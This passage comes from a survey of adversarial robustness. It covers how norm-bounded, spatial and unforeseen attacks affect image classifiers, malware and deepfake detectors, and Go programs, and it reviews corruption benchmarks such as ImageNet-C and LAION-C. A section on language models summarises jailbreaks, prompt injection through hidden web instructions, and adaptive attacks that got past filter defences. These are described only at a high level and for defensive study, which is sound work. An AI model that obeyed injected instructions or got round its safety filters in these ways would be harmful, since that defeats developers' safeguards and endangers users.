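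A spread-out attack can change every number by 0.01. A concentrated attack can change any one number by 1.

| Attack | Drop in model A's score | Drop in model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Spread-out: every number by 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Concentrated: one number by 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Training against the spread-out attack favours model A, but the concentrated attack can wipe out model A's whole score. Training against the concentrated attack favours model B, which has the opposite weakness. More data or a better search for the worst alteration would not help, because each model is already the right answer to the problem it was trained on.

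The same holds for any weighted sum with weights *wᵢ*. An L-infinity attack of size ε can move the sum by at most *ε · Σ|wᵢ|*, so training against it favours a few large weights. The L1 norm of an alteration is the sum of the sizes of its changes, *Σ|δᵢ|*. An L1 attack of size ε can move the weighted sum by at most *ε · max|wᵢ|*, so training against it favours many small weights. For an L2 attack the limit is *ε · √(Σwᵢ²)*. The square root is 1 for both models, so training against L2 attacks favours neither.

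A compromise is sometimes possible. Model C's weights are the average of the two models' weights, so it also gives the typical example a score of 1. Either attack lowers that score by about 0.5, and the answer stays correct. But if both attacks double in size, either one lowers the score to about zero.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that no compromise works for a similar problem. They used Tsipras and colleagues' artificial data, in which one number predicts the label reliably and many others predict it faintly. A spread-out attack that shifts each faint number by twice its average lean towards the label makes the faint numbers look exactly like those of the opposite class. An L1 attack of size 2 flips the reliable number. Averaged over the two attacks, any classifier is wrong at least half the time, which is no better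 than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh stress that such data are much simpler than real data, so the size of the conflict in photographs has to be measured.

### Training on several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh attacked each CIFAR-10 training image in two ways and trained a network on the more damaging result. One attack could change every color value by up to 4/255. The other limited the total change across all values (the L1 norm) to about 7.8, enough to move seven values across their full range.

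A network trained only on the L-infinity attack had a robust accuracy of 71.0 percent under that attack, but 16.4 percent when the attacker could use either the L-infinity or the L1 attack on each image, whichever worked. The best robust accuracy under the L1 attack alone was 66.2 percent. If the two kinds of robustness did not conflict, one network could reach 66.2 percent against an attacker with both options. The network trained on both attacks reached 61.1 percent, so the conflict lowered robust accuracy by about five points here, far less than in the proof.

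This network classified all of its attacked training images correctly, so its errors come from failing to generalise to new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that it may have memorised more because it couldn't learn features that resist both attacks.

The same approach failed differently on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together, and it seemed to resist gradient-based versions of all three, but attacks that use no gradients reduced its accuracy to about 50 percent. The first layer had learned to filter out any pixel value below a threshold. Most pixels in these images are black, with a value of zero, and an L-infinity attack can't raise them above the threshold. L1 and L2 attacks can raise a few of them well above it, but the gradient at zero is also zero, so a gradient-based search misses these changes.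 Training had unintentionally produced obfuscated gradients, the flaw in many early defences.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) combines the norms within a single attack. Each step of the attack uses whichever norm's best move does the most damage. Training on this attack gave about 47 percent robust accuracy against the union of L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, several points better than earlier methods. The paper also warns that Tramèr and Boneh's figures might fall if their attacks restarted from several random points. But Tramèr and Boneh report using 20 restarts on CIFAR-10, so this is probably a small concern.

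Training a network on two attacks separately doesn't prepare it for mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on L-infinity attacks and on small rotations and shifts. It classified 65.7 percent of images correctly when the attacker could choose either attack for each image. Accuracy fell to 56.0 percent when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both, with the total kept within one attack's budget. On MNIST, the same change reduced accuracy from 83.8 to 62.6 percent. Mixing L-infinity and L1 attacks reduced it less, from 61.1 to 58.0 percent. Adding every mixture to the training set would require a lot of computation, since the computation for this kind of training already grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

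### Small rotations and shifts

Brittleness to rotations and shifts matters in everyday use because cameras tilt and objects are seldom perfectly centred. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its width and height, which is three pixels in each direction on CIFAR-10. Only the angle, horizontal shift and vertical shift vary, so the attacker can try a grid of 775 combinations and keep any that fools the network.

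The table gives their results. "Random" is the accuracy after one random rotation and shift, and "worst" is the accuracy when the attacker searches the whole grid.

| Data and training | Clean | Random | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training on pixel changes | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
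| CIFAR-10, worst of ten rotations and shifts | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst of ten rotations and shifts | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Adversarial training on pixel changes barely helped networks classify CIFAR-10 images that had been rotated or shifted. On MNIST, it reduced worst-case accuracy on such images from 26.0 percent to 1.2 percent.

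Rotation can cause failures even when it doesn't cut off the corners of a picture. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border before rotating, so that nothing was lost, and the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network trained on bordered pictures still fell from 91.8 to 6.6 percent. What fills the gaps left by rotation does matter to some extent. Networks trained with black gaps did markedly worse when the gaps were filled with reflections of the picture, and vice versa.

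These results compare the two remedies on the same alterations. Random rotations and shifts are data augmentation. The "worst of ten" method, a crude form of adversarial training, draws ten random alterations of each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss. On ImageNet, augmentation barely improved worst-case accuracy and reduced clean accuracy by ten points. The worst-of-ten method raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without reducing clean accuracy, but made training take about six times as long. Engstrom and colleagues gained a little more by taking a majority vote over the network's predictions for several randomly altered copies of each test image, which brought worst-case accuracy to 82 percent on CIFAR-10 and 56 percent on ImageNet.

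Most adversarial training on pixels uses gradient-based search, which works poorly for rotations. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it left accuracy at 62.7 percent, while ten random tries reduced accuracy to 20.1 percent and a search of the full grid reduced it to 2.8 percent. Gradient-based search can get stuck at low peaks in the loss, which are a much bigger obstacle for rotations than for pixel changes.

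Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to rotations conflicts with robustness to pixel changes in their artificial problem. If the numbers form a grid, a small rotation or shift can move the one reliable number to a new place among the noisy ones. A classifier can resist this by ignoring the reliable number, but then it depends on the faint signals that a pixel attack can reverse.

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) proved another trade-off of this kind in *Can We Have It All?* and found the same pattern in real networks. Training with larger rotations lowered resistance to pixel attacks, and vice versa. They improved both at once by starting with mild alterations of each type and gradually making them harder. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) likewise treats the two kinds of robustness as goals to balance. The conflict seems real but manageable, since Tramèr and Boneh's network,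 which scored 65.7 percent against either attack, was only about five points below what separate networks trained for each attack would allow.

### Attacks that no one included in training

A defender who knows about rotations can add them to the training set. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tests protection against attacks a defender did not anticipate, using attacks built only for testing. Some search for the most damaging fog, snow, JPEG compression or patterned noise, and the paper adds a warping attack and an L1 attack. Light snow with flakes chosen by this search fools a network more reliably than heavy random snow.

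The networks classified photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. Each network's score for an attack is its accuracy across six strengths of that attack, as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by networks trained on it. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as if it had been trained on the attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score on L-infinity attacks | Average score on six unforeseen attacks |
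|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, limit 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, limit 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, limit 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, best limit tried | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity and L2 together | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Adversarial training clearly helps against attacks that were not used in training, but it gives at best about half the protection of training on those attacks directly. Beyond a certain strength, strengthening L-infinity training further raises the network's score on L-infinity attacks but lowers its score on everything else. A researcher who tested only with L-infinity attacks would conclude that the network was still improving.

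L2 training transferred best, raising the score on every unforeseen attack except fog. The linear example may explain why. L-infinity training favours a few large weights and L1 training favours many small ones, while L2 training favours neither. Adding L-infinity attacks to L2 training doubled the computation but improved the average score by only 0.2 points.

Six attacks are a small sample of what an attacker might try. A later version, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen* (2019), has nineteen attacks that are not bounded by any norm, eighteen of them new.

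Other attacks recolour parts of a picture or use an image generator to redraw it. Their designers often claim that people don't notice the changes. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 346 participants and found that people noticed the changes made by all six attacks tested, three based on recolouring and three on image generators. This weakens the case that these attacks are a hidden threat, but a network that fails on a visibly recoloured bus is still brittle if people can see that it is a bus.

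### Methods that transfer better

Networks can gain some robustness to unforeseen attacks without adversarial training. Kang and colleagues tested AugMix, a form of data augmentation that blends several randomly altered copies of a picture. It raised a standard network's average score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved clean accuracy. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0. L2 adversarial training scored much higher, at 50.7, but lowered clean accuracy by about ten points.

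Another approach is to train against a perturbation set closer to human judgement. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured the distance between two pictures by comparing the internal responses they produce in a neural network, which matches human judgements of similarity better than comparing pixels. They trained a network against the most damaging alteration within a set distance, then tested it on L2, L-infinity, warping, recolouring and JPEG attacks, which it had not trained on. Its accuracy against an attacker free to choose among all five was more than twice that of the next best method.

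*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect some robustness to transfer to unknown attacks. Its bound relates the extra error under an unknown attack to how much a network's internal features vary under the known one. Penalizing this variation during training improved accuracy on unforeseen attacks, and the best results came from combining the penalty with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. The bound can help only if the unknown attack is related closely enough to the known one, which a defender can't check in advance.

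### Ignoring changes that matter

A larger perturbation set isn't always better, because a network can learn to ignore changes that matter. If someone erases part of an 8 so that people read it as a 3, the network should classify it as a 3. A network trained to keep the same output under all changes of that size will still classify it as an 8. This failure, called excessive invariance, is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

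*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that defences against ordinary adversarial examples can make this failure more common. In its experiments, small alterations to images changed the class people saw, but not the answers of adversarially trained networks. Some of the networks had a mathematical proof that no alteration within the limit could change their answer, which guaranteed that they would be wrong on these images.

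This problem arises because an L-infinity or L2 ball has the same size around every image, while the distance to the nearest image that people would label differently varies with the image and the direction. A ball small enough to preserve the label of every image leaves out many other changes that would also preserve it, and a larger ball includes some that alter it. Bartoldson and colleagues showed, by finding invalid images, that the usual limit on CIFAR-10 is already too large for some photographs.

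### Malware and deepfake detectors

Two studies from 2026 tested transfer in systems that face real opponents. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied a detector that converts Windows programs into images, classifies them with a neural network, and receives new training data each month as malware changes. They attacked it with projected gradient descent, which makes small changes throughout the image, and MalGuise, which rewrites parts of the program without changing its behaviour and so changes only scattered parts of the image.

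Projected gradient descent got every malware sample past an undefended detector, and MalGuise got 13 percent past. Training on the matching attack reduced these rates to as little as 3.2 percent for projected gradient descent and about 5 percent for MalGuise, with little loss of ordinary detection. But projected gradient descent still succeeded every time against detectors trained on MalGuise. Detectors trained on projected gradient descent were mostly no better against MalGuise than the undefended one, and sometimes worse.

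Protection was narrow even within one kind of attack. At one setting, the best version trained on changes of up to 2/255 let through 70 percent of samples when the attack could make changes of up to 8/255, compared with 9 percent for the version trained at 8/255.

The two directions of this test are not equally informative. Projected gradient descent changes the image of a program directly, and the altered image may not correspond to any program that runs. The MalGuise defence was also a weak form of adversarial training, because Li and colleagues prepared its examples in advance against the undefended detector. A new search at every training step would have taken too long. Still, a defender can't assume that a good result against the standard attack from image research is evidence of resistance to attacks on real programs.

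Transfer was better for deepfake detectors, which distinguish real faces from altered or synthetic ones. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) tested five detectors against the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and FPBA, an attack designed for this task that also alters an image's frequency patterns. The table gives the average share of attacked images that the five detectors misclassified.

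| Trained on | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.7% | 99.6% | 85.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.4% | 50.6% | 43.4% |
| Projected gradient descent | 31.1% | 0.1% | 29.5% |
| FPBA | 32.1% | 52.3% | 1.4% |
| The two other attacks | 29.7% | 29.7% | 35.7% |

Training on any one attack cut the success rates of the others by roughly half or more, but they remained far above the rate for the attack used in training. Adding a second attack to the training helped a lot only against projected gradient descent. Against FPBA, training on both of the other attacks was slightly worse than training on projected gradient descent alone.

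Even these figures are probably too favourable. Serrano and colleagues made the test attacks using the detectors as they were before adversarial training, so the defended detectors were never tested on attacks designed for them. A search for such attacks would probably find more errors.

The gains also depended on the data. All the detectors trained on one collection of videos, and when they were tested on a different collection, most kinds of adversarial training made the attacks more successful. In tests where attacker and defender used the same design, detectors without adversarial training misclassified 53.0 percent of the attacked images from the new collection, while detectors trained on all three attacks misclassified 59.1 percent. Some of these misclassifications are ordinary errors, since the detectors were also much less accurate on clean images from the new collection.

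### Robust networks as a source of attacks

An attacker who can't inspect a network can prepare adversarial examples on another one and hope they also work on the target. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found that adversarially trained networks are especially good for preparing such attacks. They trained networks of 36 designs, then used small networks to attack larger ones on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the target's average accuracy, so lower figures mean a more successful attack.

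| Network used to prepare the attack | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarial training protected the target networks fairly well against attacks prepared on ordinary networks, but it left them less accurate than ordinary targets against attacks prepared on other robust networks. Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely on similar features, so an alteration that disrupts those features in one network disrupts them in others. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of adversarial examples, in which attacks transfer because networks learn the same patterns.

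The attack could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, four times the usual limit on ImageNet, so the result might be weaker for smaller changes. Still, it shows that testing a defence only with attacks made on ordinary networks can overstate its robustness. A company that publishes a robust network may also give attackers a better tool against other systems.

### The Go-playing programs

Robustness seems easier to achieve in Go than in image classification. The rules determine who has won, so nobody has to judge which changes preserve a label. The best programs are also far stronger than any human, and they learn by playing against an opponent, which resembles adversarial training.

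In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in more than 97 percent of games. Their program played Go so poorly that amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a threat that KataGo didn't respond to until it was too late. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

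Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to add positions from the ring attack to the program's training games. The second was to train KataGo against an attacking program, train a new attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeat this for nine rounds. The third was to build a new Go program on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, in case the weakness came from the network design.

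Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. The new attackers won 91 percent of games against the version trained on ring positions, 81 percent against the version from the nine rounds, and 78 percent against the vision transformer. Attackers generally win less often when the defending program may search more moves ahead.

Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new versions of the ring trap, so the defended programs had learned to handle particular ring positions without learning the general principle, which a human player can grasp from a few examples. This is more troubling than a failure against a new strategy, because the training had included ring traps.

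### Language models

An attacker alters a language model's input by changing the wording, and no norm measures whether two requests mean the same thing. The attacker usually wants to get a harmful reply that the developer has trained the model to refuse, or to make the model follow instructions hidden in a web page or document.

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a filter to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt. They paid people to find harmful passages that the filter missed, added these to its training data, and repeated the process. This did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text. People could still fool the filter, but the average time they needed to find a new failure rose from 20 to 44 minutes, or from 13 to 26 minutes with a tool that suggested changes of wording.

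Later defences cover many more attacks by having language models write the training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that the AI company Anthropic trained on artificial conversations, including some disguised like known attacks. On 10,000 artificial test prompts, the filters reduced the success rate of attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent. In a later public challenge, four participants got past the filters at all eight levels.

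Low failure rates in such reports depend heavily on the attacks used, as they did in the early work on images. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined twelve defences for language models, including some based on training against attacks. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the defences, but they exceeded 90 percent for most when the attacks were adapted to each defence.

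Developers now train on attacks found by automated searches and report the failures that remain. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Mitigating the Risk of Prompt Injections in Browser Use* that hidden instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser product about 1 percent of the time when the attacker adapted its attempts. The company called this a meaningful risk. OpenAI trained a model to attack its browser agent, then trained the agent on the attacks that model found. In *Continuously Hardening ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (December 2025), OpenAI said it did not expect prompt injection ever to be fully solved.

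## Data augmentation against noise, blur and other damage

Most damaged pictures result from ordinary causes, such as camera shake, ice on the lens or heavy file compression, rather than from attacks. Data augmentation, the usual remedy, works extremely well for the kinds of damage in the training set but helps unevenly with other kinds. The best recent networks still match or beat people on several kinds of damage that researchers designed to be new to them.

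### What noise does to the learned function

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what a network learns when training adds a little random noise to every input. Take a single input number *x*, and let *L(x)* be the loss there. If noise shifts *x* by a small amount *ξ*, the loss becomes approximately:

*L(x + ξ) ≈ L(x) + ξL′(x) + ½ξ²L″(x)*

Here *L′* is the slope of the loss and *L″* is its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The noise averages zero, so over many draws the middle term disappears. The average of *ξ²* is the variance of the noise, *σ²*. With many inputs and independent noise on each, the curvature terms add up:

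*average loss with noise ≈ L(x) + ½σ² Σᵢ ∂²L/∂xᵢ²*

Training with noise is therefore roughly the same as ordinary training with an added penalty on curvature. The penalty becomes simpler if the loss is the squared error, *½(y − t)²*, where *y* is the network's output and *t* is the target. Each second derivative then has two parts, *(∂y/∂xᵢ)²* and *(y − t) ∂²y/∂xᵢ²*. Bishop showed that the second part can be dropped. At the best solution, *y* is almost exactly the average target for that input, so positive and negative values of *y − t* cancel. This leaves a penalty on steep slopes:

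*½σ² Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)²*

For example, suppose the correct output at *x* = 1 is 3. The models *y = 3x* and *y = x + 2* both get it right. If noise moves *x* up or down by 0.1, the first model's output is off by 0.3 and its loss is 0.045, while the second's is off by 0.1 and its loss is 0.005, so training with noise favours the flatter model. The formula gives the same losses. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes that the correspondence is exact in linear regression, where the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. For neural networks, it holds approximately when the noise is small, the dataset is large and the network is flexible. Cross-entropy leads to a similar penalty, which gives slopes more weight where the output is close to 0 or 1.

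The penalty depends only on the function's slopes at the training examples, so it flattens the function near those examples but does not constrain it further away. Two networks can have identical slopes at every training photo and still give different answers on a photo of a foggy street.

Random noise pushes a picture equally in all directions, but most other alterations do not. The same calculation for a small alteration *δ* that averages zero gives a penalty of half the average of *(∇y · δ)²*, where *∇y* is the list of slopes. This penalty flattens the function only in the directions that *δ* moves the picture. Training a network on slight shifts to the left and right, for example, need not make it less sensitive to noise.

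### Networks trained on one kind of damage

Real damage is often too strong for Bishop's approximation, so its effects have to be measured. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared networks with people on twelve kinds of distortion. Participants saw each picture for 0.2 seconds, then a burst of noise to interrupt further processing, and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. The experiments had 82,880 trials in total.

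People did better than three standard networks on nearly every distortion. The networks' errors were also skewed towards certain categories. When the noise was strong, one network labelled almost every picture a bottle.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks from scratch, each on a single distortion, with the severity drawn at random from the levels in the test. The table gives accuracy at an intermediate severity. Random guessing would give 6.25 percent accuracy.

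| Distortion | People | Network trained on undamaged colour photographs | Network trained on this distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast cut to 5% | 47.6% | 13.1% | 89.4% |
| Blur | 49.8% | 21.1% | 92.6% |
| Only fine detail kept (high-pass filter) | 48.5% | 18.9% | 78.4% |
| Phase noise, which displaces the patterns in the picture | 57.4% | 23.3% | 81.4% |
| Uniform noise: random change to every pixel | 45.6% | 6.2% | 80.3% |
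| Salt-and-pepper noise: 20% of pixels turned black or white | not measured | 6.1% | 79.4% |

The specialised networks beat people by a wide margin wherever human scores were available. A year earlier, Dodge and Karam had reported in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) that people outperformed networks on noise and blur, even when the networks had extra training on the same damage. Dodge and Karam adapted networks already trained on clean photographs, while Geirhos and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, which may account for the difference. The later comparison also gave the networks an advantage, since they had trained on huge numbers of pictures with exactly the damage in the test.

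This skill hardly transferred between the two kinds of noise. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 10.2 percent on uniform noise. The network trained on uniform noise scored 6.2 percent on salt-and-pepper noise, no better than guessing. The second network also scored only 8.1 percent on undamaged colour photographs, which it had not been trained on. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, although Geirhos and colleagues based this claim on informal comparisons.

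Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained on both uniform and salt-and-pepper noise scored 85.4 percent on the first and 89.6 percent on the second, so a lack of capacity does not explain why networks fail on noise they were not trained on. Training on more conditions did not prevent the failure. Networks trained on every condition except one of the noises scored 11.0 percent when the missing one was uniform noise and 13.6 percent when it was salt-and-pepper noise.

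One possible reason is that the two kinds of noise require different corrections. A network can handle salt-and-pepper noise by ignoring pure black and white pixels and relying on their neighbours, but this doesn't help when every pixel is slightly wrong.

### How ImageNet-C measures robustness

If training on a corruption can produce superhuman scores on that corruption alone, a fair test has to use damage that was absent from training. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C as such a test by applying their fifteen corruptions, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation photographs. They discourage training on these corruptions and ask anyone who does to disclose it, but they allow other kinds of augmentation.

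Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For a corruption *c*, let *E(s, c)* be the network's error rate at severity *s*. The corruption error is:

*CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)*

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average corruption error over all fifteen corruptions, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 76.7. It did best on changes in brightness, with a corruption error of 57, and worst on frosted-glass blur, at 89.

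A lower mCE can simply reflect better accuracy on clean pictures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network's error rates on fog at the five severities add up to 200 percent and AlexNet's add up to 300. The network's corruption error is 67. But if the clean error rates are 24 percent for the network and 44 percent for AlexNet, fog adds 80 points to each one's total error. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative score, which subtracts the clean error first and would be 100 in this example. By that measure, robustness barely improved from AlexNet to ResNet.

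### AugMix and DeepAugment

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) trains a network on many varied but recognisable alterations of images to prepare it for unknown damage. Applying many operations in a row gives variety but soon ruins the picture, so *AugMix* uses short chains of operations and blends the results.

The program makes three copies of each training picture and applies one to three random operations to each copy, such as a rotation, a shift or a reduction in the number of colour levels. It averages the three results with random weights, then blends that average with the original in a random proportion. It does this twice to produce two altered versions of the picture.

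The network then produces a list of class probabilities for the original and for each altered version. The loss is:

*L(p_orig, y) + λ · JS(p_orig, p_mix1, p_mix2)*

The first term is the usual loss on the original picture. The second, weighted by *λ*, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average distance of the three lists from their mean. It is zero when all three lists agree. Together, the terms train the network to label the original picture correctly and to give the same answer on the altered ones.

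Hendrycks and colleagues removed operations that overlap with the test corruptions, including changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, and used no noise or blur. The table shows average error rates across four network designs on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-10.

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Standard (random flips and crops) | 29.0% |
| Cutout (hides a square of the picture) | 30.2% |
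| CutMix (pastes in part of another picture) | 30.3% |
| Adversarial training | 27.2% |
| AutoAugment (a searched set of operations, without overlaps) | 26.0% |
| Mixup (blends two pictures and their labels) | 23.5% |
| AugMix | 12.5% |

AugMix more than halved the error and helped on every corruption at every severity. On the CIFAR-100 version of the test, it reduced the error from 55.6 to 38.3 percent. It also made the network's answers more stable. One ImageNet test changes a picture slightly from frame to frame and gives a score based on how often the network's answer changes. AugMix reduced that score from 57.2 to 37.4 percent. Adversarial training barely helped with corruptions, even though it takes far more computation.

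*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepAugment, which alters training pictures in ways that nobody has to design by hand. It passes each picture through a network built to reproduce or sharpen images, after randomly disrupting that network's weights and internal signals. The resulting picture has odd textures, colours or smears but usually remains recognisable. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, DeepAugment reduced the mCE from 76.7 to 60.4, and combining it with AugMix reduced it to 53.6. Despite this large gain, errors on damaged pictures were still more than half as frequent with the combined method as with AlexNet.

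### Why the gains are uneven

One explanation is that corruptions disturb patterns of different scales. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes from light to dark, and high frequencies are fine detail. Fog mostly alters low frequencies, while noise adds a great deal at high ones. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin and colleagues tested networks by adding one wave pattern at a time to images. Both adversarial training and training with random noise made networks less sensitive to fine patterns. These networks did better on noise and blur but worse on fog and low contrast, presumably because they relied more on the broad patterns that fog and low contrast disturb.

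The frequency account fits other results. In the tests by Kang and colleagues described earlier, L2 adversarial training helped against every unforeseen attack except fog. Some of the figures from Geirhos and colleagues also fit. Blur removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter leaves only fine detail. Training on blur lowered accuracy on high-pass pictures from 18.9 to 11.9 percent, and training on high-pass pictures lowered accuracy on blurred ones from 21.1 to 11.7 percent. But training on blur raised accuracy on low-contrast pictures from 13.1 to 39.8 percent and on pictures with phase noise from 23.3 to 46.6 percent.

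Frequency can't fully explain these results, because it does not explain the failure to transfer between uniform and salt-and-pepper noise. Both alter each pixel independently, so they spread over all frequencies in much the same way.

In *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie proposed more generally that augmentation helps to the extent that it resembles the test corruption. They used a network's internal features to measure how close each corruption was to the nearest alterations an augmentation method produced. Error tended to be lower when the match was closer. They then built a new set of corruptions that looked unlike those in ImageNet-C, and several leading methods did markedly worse on it.

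This casts some doubt on AugMix's results, even though AugMix excluded operations that overlap with the test corruptions. An operation can resemble a corruption without sharing its name. For example, averaging several slightly shifted copies of a photograph blurs its edges, so AugMix probably exposes networks to something like blur. Its gains still matter, since real cameras produce blur too, but a good ImageNet-C score is weaker evidence that a network can handle entirely new kinds of damage.

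### Errors in noise and adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that errors on random noise and vulnerability to adversarial attacks are closely linked. Suppose a network misclassifies 1 percent of the noisy copies of a photograph, and that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can push the image across it, and that part has standard deviation *σ*, the same as the noise on each pixel value. A bell curve exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1 percent of the time, so the boundary must be 2.33*σ* from the original photograph.

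For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 pixel values and *σ* = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore at an L2 distance of only 0.23. A typical noisy copy is about 39 away from the original, so an attacker who knows the right direction needs a change less than a hundredth as large as the noise. Whatever the shape of the boundary, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33*σ* of an error, by a standard theorem about normal distributions.

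We should therefore expect small adversarial examples in any network that makes even occasional mistakes in noise. The calculation also shows why training on random noise is a poor defence. To double the distance to a flat boundary, training would have to reduce the error rate in noise from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Errors that rare would hardly ever show up in randomly noised copies. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise found that training on random noise left their network almost as easy to fool as before.

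Ford and colleagues recommended also testing adversarial defences on random noise, because a defence that only obstructs the attacker's gradient should leave errors on noisy inputs unchanged. The test has limits, though. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the defence Adversarial Logit Pairing made networks considerably steadier under everyday changes, even though attackers had already found a way around it.

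### Networks trained on the web

ImageNet-C is meant to test networks on corruptions they have not seen before. That was a reasonable assumption for networks trained only on ImageNet, but many newer ones are trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures in LAION-400M, a widely used collection of such images. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect training on similar damage.

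Their replacement uses six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another image of a similar average colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, slanted strokes.
- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Luminance checkerboard makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with circles, squares and stars.
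- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.

Each distortion has five levels, and Li and colleagues set the hardest so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess. LAION-C contains 131,040 pictures in 16 broad categories. On a common measure of the difference between image collections, its distance from LAION's pictures is about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

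The researchers tested 58 vision models and two multimodal models, which take both text and images as input. Nineteen people also classified 11,400 pictures in the laboratory, viewing each for 2.5 seconds. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA giant | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
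| EVA-02 large | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

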